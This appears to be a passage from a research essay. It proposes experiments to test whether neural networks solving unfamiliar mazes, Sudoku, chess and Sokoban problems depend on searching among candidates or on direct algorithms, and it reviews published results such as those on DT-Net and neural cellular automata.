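Suppose the researcher sets the threshold at a two-bit rise in dependence on evaluation. On familiar problems, the network solves 96%, or 48% with its evaluation disabled, so its dependence is one bit. On the least familiar problems, it solves 80%. If disabling evaluation reduces this to 10%, the dependence is three bits and the prediction succeeds. If the success rate falls only to 40%, the dependence is still one bit and the prediction fails, even though the network did well on unfamiliar problems.

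New problems are often harder, and a network might evaluate more candidates because of the difficulty rather than the novelty. To separate the two, the researcher can train a second copy of the network on problems of the supposedly new kind, then test both copies on the same held-out problems of that kind. The problems are equally hard for both copies but familiar only to the second, so the first should depend more on evaluating candidates.

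Each of these results would count against the claim for the network in question:

- The network solves the new problems, but its dependence on evaluation stays flat, falls, or rises by less than the threshold.
- Disturbing some equally active part of the network, which has no role in evaluation, does just as much damage.
- The rival predicts the network's answers to the new problems, including the wrong ones, better than a search does.
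- The copy that trained on the new kind of problem depends on evaluation just as much as the copy that didn't.

If the network fails nearly all the new problems, the experiment is inconclusive, because the argument is only about problems that networks solve. It is also inconclusive if the researcher can't find an evaluation step to disable, since the step may be there in an unfamiliar form. A positive result would support a claim about one network and one class of problems, but it would not show that every network that can solve such problems must search.

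### Maze networks on unfamiliar mazes

Studies of maze-solving networks come close to such a test. Researchers usually train a network on small mazes and let it run for longer on large ones. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), recurrent networks solved about half of the large mazes in 20 iterations. With five more iterations, some solved over 70%.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested a stronger recurrent network, DT-Net, on several kinds of novelty. DT-Net had been trained on 50,000 loop-free mazes. Each maze had 25 rooms and was drawn as an image of 9 by 9 squares, some of them taken up by walls. The training set contained less than one in 10,000 of the possible layouts.

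| Change to the mazes | Result for DT-Net |
|---|---|
| **Larger, up to 99 by 99 squares (2,500 rooms)** | Solved all 100 test mazes of each size, with 3,000 iterations |
| **More than one door allowed in the starting room** | Accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% |
| **Loops** | Accuracy fell rapidly as loops became more common, and running beyond 30 iterations did not help |

The researchers also tested a rival explanation, the direct algorithm that closes dead ends. They could test it because the loops make that algorithm fail in a recognizable way. In the maze below, the start is room 1 and the exit is room 9.

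```
1 - 2 - 3
|
4 - 5 - 6
|   |
7 - 8 - 9
```

The algorithm closes rooms 3 and 6, then room 2. It then stops because rooms 5 and 7 each have two open doors. Its answer includes both ways around the loop, whereas a process that compared the two routes would return only one. DT-Net made the same mistake. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output matched the algorithm's 98.8% of the time. Knutson and colleagues also cite earlier work with some evidence that the intermediate steps match.

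DT-Net's results on larger mazes are a clear counterexample to the idea that generalizing far beyond the training problems requires candidate search. DT-Net solved mazes with 100 times as many rooms as its training mazes, and a direct algorithm best explains its answers. If someone had registered the testable version of the search claim for DT-Net, with closing dead ends as the rival explanation, the results would have supported closing dead ends.

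However, DT-Net failed on more than a quarter of the mazes whose starting room had several doors, even though closing dead ends works just as well on them. Every training maze started at a dead end, so these mazes were new to DT-Net but no harder for the algorithm, which is a rare combination. The researchers described DT-Net as having only approximately learned to fill dead ends.

They then trained new networks on 9 by 9 mazes that included some with loops. Even a tiny proportion of loops greatly improved DT-Net's overall accuracy, perhaps because it began to imitate a different kind of algorithm. But the new networks did worse on larger mazes, and the researchers could not identify any algorithm in them. A network can evidently get better at one kind of novel maze and worse at another, so a claim about "novel mazes" should specify how they differ from the training mazes.

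*Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that handles even larger mazes. The network has about 10,000 weights and consists of a grid of identical cells, each receiving information only from its immediate neighbors. After three minutes of training on 9 by 9 mazes, it solved all the 201 by 201 test mazes. A network with DT-Net's design solved 74.0% of them, but it ran for only 2,000 iterations, fewer than Knutson and colleagues allowed for smaller mazes.

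Activity in this network first spreads along many corridors at once. Waves then travel back from the dead ends and erase the wrong turns until one route remains. This is closer to candidate search than DT-Net's method is, because the network represents wrong routes before it eliminates them. But it eliminates them because they lead nowhere, much as the direct algorithm does, and not because they are worse than another route.

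Etcheverry and colleagues show a run on a maze with several possible routes in which the network first produced a valid route, then a shorter one, and finally the shortest. Something in the network seems to favor short routes. To find out how much the network depends on it, one would have to disable it in both familiar and unfamiliar mazes.

Running time can't replace that measurement. The network ran for 300 iterations on mazes of 13 by 13 squares and for 13,000 on the largest ones, but closing dead ends also takes longer in larger mazes.

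Success on mazes of another style also doesn't reveal the mechanism. In *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), a related network trained on 30 by 30 mazes was tested on 1,000 mazes from a different generator, with different corridor shapes and wall density. It found a valid route in all of them and the shortest route in 99.4%. This is good evidence that the network had learned a reusable procedure, but that procedure could be either a search or a direct algorithm.

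### Sudoku, chess and Sokoban

Etcheverry and colleagues' Sudoku experiment comes closer to measuring dependence on evaluation. They trained their network on puzzles with at least 31 digits filled in and tested it on puzzles with as few as 17. A single run solved 66.1% of the test puzzles. Random variation makes each run different, so they also ran the network 2,048 times per puzzle and kept the answer with the highest confidence across its cells. This raised the share of puzzles solved to 98.5%.

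The runs supply candidates and the confidence score rates them, so the procedure as a whole is a candidate search around the network. Choosing among runs contributed about 0.6 bits, going by the two scores. The testable version of the argument predicts a smaller contribution on puzzles like those in training. But puzzles with fewer digits are usually harder as well, so a fair test would also need a copy of the network that had trained on them.

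Researchers can compare a chess network with a program that is known to search. Mészáros and colleagues entered their network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess but fifth in Chess960, where the starting positions were unfamiliar. But its Lichess ratings, from games against people and other programs, were about the same in ordinary chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571).

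The researchers suggest that Stockfish searches the same way in both games, while people rely much more on patterns and memorized openings. If so, the network lost ground to a program that didn't depend on familiar openings and kept level with players who did. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the network makes up for unfamiliarity by searching more, since a search that uses a learned evaluation could also perform worse in unfamiliar positions.

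The Sokoban network is the best candidate for a full test, because researchers have already found the signals it uses to reject failed routes and know how to interfere with them. Networks of this design can handle extra boxes as well as larger levels. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent trained on levels with four boxes still forms plans that connect boxes to targets when there are five or six. The paper treats this as further evidence that the agent searches for plans, but applying the same local rules more often could also produce a plan that works with six boxes.

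A researcher could block the rejecting signals on levels with four boxes and on levels with six, and compare how far the solve rate falls. One control would be an equally large disturbance elsewhere in the network. Another would be a second network trained on six boxes, which would show how much of any larger fall came from the extra boxes alone. If the first network solved the six-box levels and depended no more on rejecting routes there than on the four-box levels, the prediction would have failed for that network.
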